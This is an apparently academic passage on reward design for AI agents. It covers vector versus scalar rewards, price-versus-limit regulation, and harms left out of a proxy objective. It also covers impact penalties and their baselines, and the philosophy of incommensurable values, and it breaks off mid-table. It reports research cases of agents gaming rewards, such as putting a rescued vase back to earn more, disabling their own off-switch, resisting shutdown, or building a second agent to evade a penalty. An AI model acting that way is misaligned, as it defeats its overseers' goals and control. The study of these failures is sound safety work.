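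Putting already public figures where investors will see them can apparently change how companies behave. A 2010 US law required listed mining companies to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the mine regulator already published the same records online. Christensen and three colleagues reported in 2017 that official citations then fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Labour productivity also fell, by about 1%.

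Both results are good evidence that reporting a harm can reduce it, but they don't support the vector claim, because neither study tested whether charging the firms more for the harm would have reduced it as much.

Reporting rules also leave out many emissions. Companies distinguish the emissions from their own production and purchased energy from those of their suppliers and customers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that the second group is on average 11.4 times as large as the first. A firm that reports only the first group can therefore improve its figures by buying parts that it used to make. Other firms don't report at all. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024) found that of 2,124 private French firms subject to a reporting law, only 1,137, or about 53%, had ever filed. Where the law doesn't require reports, firms usually don't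 report, and Bolton, Reichelstein and colleagues write in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosures and the Path to Net Zero* that the overwhelming majority of the world's listed companies don't disclose their emissions.

There is less evidence about national accounts. The number of countries compiling SEEA accounts rose from 54 in 2014 to 98 in 2025, but the 2025 survey covered only which accounts they had compiled, not whether those accounts had changed any decisions.

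The best-known case of accounts that people kept but ignored is the "triple bottom line." John Elkington, a British consultant, coined the phrase in 1994 for the idea that companies should track their social and environmental results as well as their profits. The idea spread widely, but in *25 Years Ago I Coined the Phrase "Triple Bottom Line"*, Elkington (2018) announced a "recall" of it, as if it were a faulty product. Companies were producing thousands of reports a year, yet executives who would "move heaven and earth" to meet a profit target very rarely did the same for social or environmental targets. He also thought that the many rival frameworks gave companies an excuse for doing nothing.

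This is only one man's judgement, though it carries some weight because his own firm sells advice on the triple bottom line. *Actually, There's Nothing Wrong With The Triple Bottom Line*, a reply on the business site TriplePundit, attributes the problem to how companies have implemented the framework rather than to the framework itself. That may be right, but the framework leaves out the most important part, because it lets a company record three results while paying its managers for only one.

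Elkington would like companies to adopt a stricter reading, which he credits to Patrick Thomas, a former head of the chemicals company Covestro. It requires progress on at least two of the three dimensions and no effect on the third. This comes close to requiring that each new plan Pareto-dominate the old one, and in the factory it would block every change. Switching from full production to the cleaner process reduces output, and switching from shutdown to the cleaner process adds pollution.

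### When a limit works better than a price

A separate account of a harm is more effective when it has a limit. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, analyzed when a regulator should set a limit and when it should set a price. With full information, the choice makes no difference. For example, a tannery might discharge three tonnes whether the government taxes it $50 a tonne or forbids it to discharge more than three. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know what it will cost the firm to pollute less. A tax then fixes what the firm will pay to prevent one more tonne but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, whereas a limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost uncertain.

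Suppose officials want a mill to prevent some of the waste it releases into a river, and each tonne it prevents costs $10 more than the one before. Their estimate of the cost is equally likely to be $20 a tonne too high or $20 too low. Under a limit, the mill prevents the planned amount in either case. Under a tax, it prevents two tonnes fewer than planned if the cost is higher than estimated, and two tonnes more if it is lower. The tax therefore saves an average of $20 in prevention costs, but the varying amount of waste increases the average damage to the river. If each further tonne of waste does $2 more damage than the last, the increase is $4, and the tax is better by $16. If each further tonne does $30 more damage than the last, the increase is $60, and the limit is better by $40.

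Weitzman's general result is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where Δ is the advantage of a price over a limit. The variance σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, and C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the firm cleans up more. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each further tonne prevented does less good. In the example, σ² is 400, C″ is 10, and B″ is −2 or −30. A limit is therefore better when the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve. The formula treats both curves as quadratic near the target, and it assumes that errors about costs have nothing to do with errors about benefits.

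The benefit curve bends most sharply near a point where a little more pollution does much more harm. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Prices look better when many polluters have costs that vary independently, because a common price divides the clean-up cheaply among them, as the tax did between the two mills. Tradable quotas have the same advantage, but they assume that a tonne of pollution in one place is equivalent to a tonne in another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If two factories discharge into different rivers, a trade between them could keep total pollution constant and still make one river unfit for swimming.

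A designer who sets a penalty without knowing what options an agent will find is in much the same position as Weitzman's regulator. The designer has the most reason to prefer a limit to a penalty when the harm gets worse suddenly.

### The factory with a limit of 6 units

Suppose the factory's owners allow 6 units of pollution a week and tell the controller to produce as much as it can within that limit. Full production emits 10 units, which exceeds the limit. The cleaner process and shutdown both stay within it, and the controller chooses the cleaner process because it yields 4 units of output and shutdown yields none.

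No price per unit of pollution could have produced that choice. Weitzman notes in a footnote that a price can match any quantity only under certain assumptions about the shape of the curves. The factory's three plans don't meet those assumptions. The owners don't need to get the limit exactly right, because any limit from 5 up to just under 10 gives the same result. But a limit of 4.9 shuts the factory down, so a small change in a limit can change the outcome as abruptly as a small change in a price.

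The limit still implies a view about how much output is worth giving up to prevent pollution. When the owners move from full production to the cleaner process, they give up 6 units of output to prevent 5 units of pollution, or 1.2 units of output per unit of pollution. They could prevent the other 5 units of pollution by giving up the last 4 units of output, or 0.8 per unit, but they choose not to. Making the first trade and refusing the second makes sense if pollution is much more harmful above 6 units than below, as it might be if people swim in the river. If every unit did the same harm, the owners would do at least as well with one of the other two plans.

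The limit also gives the controller no reason to pollute less than it allows. If engineers found a process with output 4.1 and pollution 6, the controller would switch to it, adding one unit of pollution to gain a tenth of a unit of output. The owners could prevent this by also applying a small penalty to each unit of pollution within the limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning trains agents under limits like this one, with the harm as a separate signal. But for a single weekly choice, a scalar reward can enforce the same limit. If the reward is output minus 5 for every unit of pollution above 6, full production scores 10 − 20 = −10, the cleaner process scores 4 and shutdown scores 0. The controller picks the cleaner process without receiving a separate pollution figure, though whoever calculates the reward still has to measure the pollution and compare it with 6.

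## Harms that have no entry in the reward

When river pollution was limited to 6 units, the factory's controller switched to the cleaner process. Suppose this process pollutes less because it washes the product with well water instead of solvents, and the factory's wells share groundwater with nearby farms. A third column shows how much water each plan uses.

| Weekly plan | Output | River pollution | Groundwater drawn |
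|---|---|---|---|
| Full production | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleaner process | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller receives figures only for output and pollution, so it still chooses the cleaner process, which uses 9 units of groundwater a week. A controller rewarded for output alone would have used 2 units. Adding an entry for pollution has helped the river but harmed the farmers' wells.

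The most serious objection to vector rewards is that an agent has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out, and a limit on one harm can push it towards another. Pareto dominance doesn't solve this problem. If engineers found a process with output 4, pollution 4.9 and groundwater use of 50, it would dominate the cleaner process on output and pollution, the two listed objectives, so any rule that respects dominance would rank it higher.

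Scalar rewards have the same weakness. A reward of output minus 5 for every unit of pollution above 6 also leads the controller to the cleaner process, and the farmers lose the same amount of water. Unlisted harms are therefore no reason to prefer a scalar to a vector, but they limit what either can achieve.

### Why optimization uses up what the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective eventually does more harm than good. They describe the state of the world by L *attributes*, each a number that measures something a person values, such as clean water or free time. The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. So does a cost function C(s), which has to stay at or below zero:

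C(s) ≤ 0

This constraint represents limited resources, since having more of one thing uses up money, land or time that could have gone to another. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

The designer gives a robot a *proxy*, an objective that covers only J of the L attributes and correctly rises with each of those J. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

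If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the robot has stopped while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the proxy as a single number, but their argument also applies to a vector. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can improve one listed attribute without making any other worse, so the state is not Pareto-optimal on the listed attributes. Every Pareto-optimal state in this model therefore has every omitted attribute at its minimum, and the designer can't avoid this by choosing a different point on the Pareto front. An agent that stopped as soon as its results were good enough might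 leave some omitted attributes above their minimum, though its reward wouldn't favor doing so.

Running an attribute down to its minimum may do little damage, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns when the person ends up worse off. The robot will eventually push utility below any given level u, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Second, at every utility level, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are usually enough for this, because each further unit of a listed good adds less utility for the resources it uses. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete proxies let the robot keep returning to states worth at least u.

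Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and if it increases the two together, the total reaches 20. But it keeps increasing them until they are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Their plot shows a similar rise and fall, and whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, the site eventually ended up worse off than it began. A designer who tested such a system only in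 its early stages would conclude that the proxy worked.

The theorem requires only one omitted attribute, so it still applies when a designer lists 99 out of 100. But it describes where unlimited optimization ends, not how much damage a real agent does before someone stops it, and a longer list does leave the agent fewer attributes to deplete.

The shared constraint is also a strong assumption, because it means the robot can always trade a little of any omitted good for a little of a listed one. The factory can do this with groundwater but not with the birds that nest on its roof, since killing them would not raise output. The theorem is therefore more convincing for harms that save the agent something than for accidents. The model also includes only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the preferences of several people to later work. It describes incomplete instructions from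 that person, but an externality also affects someone who gave no instructions.

Listing every attribute is not enough if one entry is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the reward includes a small bonus for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The agent stays there and collects the bonus, because reaching the goal would commit it to a long stretch with little reward.

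### Freezing the unlisted attributes or revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. Such a robot is hard to build because it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has named.

The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. They should list the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses:

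sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

For the website, this sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first pair at the start. Once revenue and engagement pass 5, the sensitivity is higher for diversity and well-being, and the designers should reward that pair instead.

Revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, doesn't prevent them from changing its objective, and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot might give up a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. Even with an efficient robot, revision can stall before the world reaches its best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies does reach that state. At each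 step, people list the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

A vector reward makes some revisions easier, because the designer can change the weight on an existing entry without measuring anything new. But accounting for an omitted harm requires a new entry, and that means measuring the harm. The factory's owners can't put a weight on groundwater until someone installs a meter, and the website's designers left out well-being because it was so hard to measure.

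### Harms that the operator knows about

The factory's owners may know exactly how much groundwater they use and still leave it out of the reward. *Aligned with Whom* uses two invented developers to show the difference between an oversight and a choice. One wants an unbiased program for screening job applicants, so he removes race from the data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the system doesn't do what its operator wanted. The other developer builds a recommender that keeps people on a social network. He finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarization and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what its operator wants but harms other people.

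Better tools for finding missing attributes would help the first developer but not the second. If the falling water table harms only the farmers, the factory's owners are in much the same position as the man with the recommender. If they added a limit of 8 units on groundwater, only shutdown would satisfy both limits, and the owners would give up 4 units of output a week for their neighbours' benefit. Being able to add a third entry to the vector doesn't change that trade-off. Even if the controller were a language model that knew farmers need water, its reward would give it no reason to act on that knowledge.

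For this reason, *Aligned with Whom* proposes using laws, social norms and markets, as well as better engineering, to bring about social alignment. A regulator could require the factory to include groundwater in its controller's objective. Separate entries might make that rule easier to enforce, because an inspector could see at once whether groundwater was listed. The advantage is fairly small, since an inspector could also read the formula for a scalar reward.

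### A catch-all penalty for change

A designer who can't list every harm can use an impact measure to penalize change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form of the reward:

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, and β is the weight of the penalty. The *baseline* s′ is a state to compare s with, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* d is the distance between s and s′. The penalty is a catch-all for harms that nobody listed. This formula subtracts it from the task reward, but a designer can also keep it as a separate component of a vector, as Vamplew and colleagues have done.

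A simple deviation measure would ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that an agent can't undo breaking one vase or breaking a hundred, so both would get the maximum penalty. *Relative reachability* instead looks at how many states the agent has cut itself off from. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards 0 as the journey gets longer or less certain. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

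d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, four of which include an intact vase. If the agent could have reached all ten by leaving the vase alone, and journey length doesn't matter, then breaking it costs 4/10 = 0.4.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. They scored that route as 0 and the safe route as 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. However, they chose the weight β for each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Someone who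 had that measure could have used it as the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a suitable weight exists, but not that a designer could find it without that measure.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty, *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which it doesn't try to maximize. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn from then on if it took action a in state s. The penalty is the total amount by which the action changes these figures, compared with doing nothing (∅):

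Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The extra rewards don't have to include the one the designer should have written. Breaking a machine makes it harder to do almost anything that needs the machine, so even randomly chosen rewards may register the damage. The method calculates a whole vector of values, one for each extra reward, but turns them into one number before the agent chooses. It is therefore an example of a scalar reward that covers some unlisted harms.

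Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five grid worlds, each testing for a different kind of bad behaviour. An ordinary agent behaved well in two of them, an agent using relative reachability in three, and their own agent in all five. But their agent had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned the task reward by trial and error failed in the world where it could disable its own off-switch. They attributed their agent's advantage over relative reachability to its different baseline and its penalty on increases as well as decreases. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted both.

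*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported a harder test in SafeLife, a game where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules and each world has billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns unrelated to the task. The penalty used a single extra reward, which the agent learned by exploring at random.

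| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced damage in every task, even though no one told the agent that green cells mattered. But the agent still did between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage it did without the penalty. With a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent did less damage in two of the tasks but also earned less reward.

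### Counting what happens to others

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself could do next. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures "indexical". They can miss harms to other people. A factory controller that keeps the neighbours awake with noise has closed off none of its own options, because it can stop the noise at any time. Drawing down an aquifer that refills slowly does make some states harder to reach, but the measures can detect this only if the controller's model of the world includes the water level.

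Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues count the effects on others directly. When their agent finishes in state s′, its final reward is

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and the α's are the caring coefficients. V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do from state s′. The agent averages this over the possibilities it considers, weighting each by its probability P(V). V can reflect people's welfare as well as their ability to get things done afterwards. A more cautious version considers only whoever would do worst. Another version penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off.

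In a 2021 experiment, two agents in a simulated workshop needed the same key at the same time. Each agent lost a point at every step. The first agent's reward also included the second agent's reward, multiplied by a coefficient α₂.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
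| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low coefficient, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't finish its work. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 makes it worthwhile. Above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which transfers 8 points to the second with no net gain. The designer has a lot of room for error because the first agent gives up so little by returning the key. Protecting the farmers' water would require a much larger sacrifice from the factory.

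This approach is the closest of the three to what economists mean by an externality, but it requires the most information. The agent needs some idea of who else will be affected and what they want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain a realistic one. They acknowledge that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. In some cases the agent may also have a reason never to finish its task, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end.

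### Choosing a baseline

Every impact measure compares the effects of the agent's actions with a baseline that the designer chooses. Using the starting state as the baseline can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline with relative reachability in a sushi restaurant where a customer was about to eat a dish on a conveyor belt. The agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change.

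Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. In several versions, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. therefore preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This prevented both kinds of behaviour in their tests, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes a further problem, in which an agent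 opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent gets the penalty when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

They recommended returning to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door. To stop it from also putting rescued vases back on the belt, they suggested rewarding it for as long as its task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such an agent would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would keep earning reward after finishing. They consider the choice of baseline an open problem.

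### Deciding which changes matter

The deviation measure has to treat some changes as more important than others. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste, so it may choose a reaction that emits a small amount of poison over one that emits a larger amount of oxygen. Similarly, if the factory's designer measures impact as units of pollution plus units of groundwater drawn, full production scores 12 and the cleaner process scores 14, so the cleaner process looks worse on both output and impact. If a unit of pollution counts three times as much as a unit of groundwater, the scores become 32 and 24, and the cleaner process has the smaller impact.

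To choose that factor of three, someone has to identify the harms and say how bad each one is, which a catch-all entry was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel discuss an extreme case in which an agent's actions might shift the Earth's motion very slightly and, over a billion years, displace so much mass that killing everyone alive would hardly register by comparison. Nobody cares about the orbits that much, but a measure that treats all matter alike can't reflect this.

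Penalizing good changes along with bad ones can also discourage an agent from doing good. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent might find a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air and leave it unused because that would count as impact. Turner and colleagues still penalize increases in the agent's abilities, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But Naiff and Goel explain that an agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a second agent whose growing abilities don't count towards the first agent's score.

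### Setting the penalty weight

The agent still causes the harm if the penalty's weight is too low, and does nothing useful if it is too high. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra rewards. This made the penalty divided by its scale equal to 1. With a weight of λ, reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never went there. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough weight stopped moving.

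Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight β on impact and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to harmful behaviour, as would happen in the factory. If impact is pollution plus groundwater, the rewards are 10 − 12β for full production, 4 − 14β for the cleaner process and 0 for shutdown. The factory stays shut until β falls below about 0.83, and then it goes to full production.

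A newer approach adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is working. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, raising its weight after each observed harm and lowering it slightly otherwise. In tests on coding tasks and text games, this kept the rate of harm close to the set target. The weight rises only when someone has recognized a harm, so it would not respond to a falling water table that nobody was monitoring.

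## Whether different harms can be measured on one scale

To combine river pollution and groundwater into one measure of impact, the factory's designer had to decide how much each counted, and chose to count a unit of pollution three times as much as a unit of groundwater. Some philosophers and economists think that for many pairs of harms no such figure is correct, so learning more about the harms would not reveal one. If they are right, that looks like a good reason to keep the harms in separate entries of a vector.

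People who object to putting two harms on one scale don't all mean the same thing. Some mean only that the harms have no common unit, so nobody can say how many times worse one is than the other. Others mean that nobody can rank them. Still others think it would be wrong to accept more of one harm in return for less of the other, whether or not someone could rank them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Taken literally, it means that two goods lack a common measure. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and they don't compare in any other way. Some writers use the two words interchangeably.

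### Ranking without a common unit

In 1919 the philosopher Otto Neurath compared two factories with identical output. One used 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, the owners could add up the cost of labour and coal to see which factory was cheaper. Neurath was planning for a socialist economy without such prices, and he argued that the choice depended on whether water or solar power would one day replace coal. If neither did, burning too much coal now might leave thousands of people to freeze later. He saw no way to reduce the two plans to one unit, so he wanted planners to calculate in physical quantities. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that economic calculation was impossible without prices.

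In *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) agree with Neurath that there is no common unit, but deny that rational choice needs one. Under what they call *strong comparability*, a single comparative term ranks every possible action. Under *weak comparability*, no single term does, but people can still choose rationally by practical judgement. Some cases need hardly any judgement. For example, Neurath's planner could reject a factory that used 300 workers and 50 tons of coal, because the second factory uses less coal and no more workers.

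Part of their argument concerns the word "good". Calling one economist better than another doesn't settle who is the better person, and a river mouth may be a good habitat but a bad harbour. This is true, but a minister deciding whether to build the harbour must ask which use of the site would be better overall, a question that covers both uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a similar reply from Chang, who points out that two goods may be comparable even if they share no valuable property.

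In practice, Martinez-Alier and colleagues recommend a table of options and criteria, much like the one for the factory's three plans. They object to *compensatory* methods, in which a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. They agree with their critics that computing an overall utility this way doesn't really differ from cost-benefit analysis. They would limit such offsetting, for instance with a veto threshold that rules out any option scoring too badly on one criterion. As a general rule, they also don't believe in solving these problems by algorithm. That is reasonable for a public inquiry with months to deliberate, but the factory's controller can only follow an algorithm, so someone must either make the judgement each week or write it into a rule beforehand.

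### Goods that people refuse to trade

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks this is because a person who would measure companionship in money isn't capable of having it. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the offer would be acting against reason, and in his view they have only chosen another kind of life. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

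Martinez-Alier and colleagues give an environmental case. The Uwa people of Colombia declared their land sacred in order to keep foreign oil companies from exploring it. But anyone who would refuse every possible sum for the land has no trouble ranking the options, since keeping the land comes first whatever the offer. If the two options really could not be ranked, nobody would do anything wrong by selling. A designer who agrees with the Uwa should therefore forbid the agent to drill, because a separate entry for damage to the land doesn't stop the agent from trading it for oil. (When both goods vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent a ranking that puts one of them ahead of any amount of the other, but such a ranking still leaves no pair of options undecided.)

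The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people often have no good reason to compare two goods. Ranking every work of art would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying", and an idle Sunday afternoon is better left to whim. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship should think about what they owe to each, not about which is worth more. Anderson holds that when a comparison has no practical use, it is neither true nor false that one good is better. Chang replies that people do sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, and that few choices are like a free Sunday. Chang's reply is stronger for reward design, because a controller that must choose a plan every week always has a practical use for the comparison.

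Regret is also poor evidence that two goods can't be compared. James Griffin calls a loss *irreplaceable* when the gain doesn't replace what was lost, and he warns against mistaking irreplaceability for incommensurability. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Similarly, the factory's owners might be sure that their output was worth the damage to the river and still regret the damage.

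### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options can't be ranked as better, worse or equal uses another of Raz's examples, a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. It has the following steps:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
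3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. The two original careers are therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so critics have to deny one of them. Some suggest that one career is better but the person can't tell which. If two heaps of gravel look about the same size, adding a pebble to one doesn't help anybody see which is heavier, though each has a definite weight. Likewise, if the rise in salary is smaller than the person's uncertainty about the careers, it won't change their answer, even if one career is better. Derek Parfit, who used a similar example about two poets and a novelist, held that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". His view is plausible for somebody who has spent years in both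 professions, but an example can't prove it, because nobody knows the full facts about two careers.

Another reply is that the ranking is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. "Better than" may also have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together, so incommensurability should be rejected. His argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have produced many counterexamples. A simpler argument is that everybody already accepts vagueness, so if it explains these cases, we don't need a more mysterious explanation. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes the same two interpretations of preferences, which may be incomplete or merely indeterminate.

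The small-improvement argument is good evidence that people don't treat such options as exactly equal, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The difference matters when designing a reward. If there is a right price for pollution and the designer doesn't know it, the designer can study the question and assign each possible price a probability. Using the probability-weighted average price then gives the right expected reward, provided that the reward is output minus price times pollution and that pollution doesn't affect those probabilities. If there is no right price, the designer has only a range of acceptable prices, with nothing to assign probabilities to.

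The argument is more convincing about what people prefer than about what is better. The factory's owners may never have formed a preference between a certain amount of output and a cleaner river, in which case they have none to discover. Versions of the argument about preferences are older than Raz's. The decision theorist Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

### Parity

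In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but not the conclusion that the options are incomparable. They may instead be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their arts are too different for them to be equally creative. Chang still thinks they are comparable. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. If a small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable to the next sculptor up the line, and so on back to Michelangelo.

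Critics have asked whether the chain of sculptors repeats an old fallacy. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who keeps losing hairs ends up bald. An argument with many small steps can reach a false conclusion even if every step seems plausible, so the chain is weak support for a fourth relation.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity without the chain. One option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if a reasonable person may prefer either. The factory's owners could then reasonably choose either full production or a shutdown. Chang thinks parity matters because it can justify a choice, whereas incomparability can't. The distinction makes little difference for the controller, which has to pick a plan in either case.

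### Representing incomplete preferences with several utilities

Expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal footing in the 1940s, explains when a single number can represent a person's preferences. It covers choices between *lotteries*, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It assumes:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
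- *Transitivity*: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- *Continuity*: preferences don't jump when probabilities change by a tiny amount.

Someone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximizing the average value of one utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. The economist Robert Aumann considered it the most questionable of the axioms and "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a version of the theory that does not require completeness. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which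 was false as stated but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

The standard result today comes from Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, who published it in 2004. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

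Here p ≿ q means that the person likes p at least as much as q, and E_p[u] is the average utility of p according to the function u. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, interprets this as unanimity, as if the person were a committee whose members each had complete preferences and which preferred an option only when no member objected. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assumed that the set of possible outcomes is compact. Leonetti proves a similar result for lotteries over any finite or countable list of outcomes, which is enough for a factory with a few plans.

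Leaving groundwater aside, suppose the factory's owners accept any weight from 0.9 to 1.1 units of output for each unit of pollution. Each weight gives a utility function equal to output minus the weight times pollution. Utility is linear in the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Weekly plan | Utility at a price of 0.9 | Utility at a price of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
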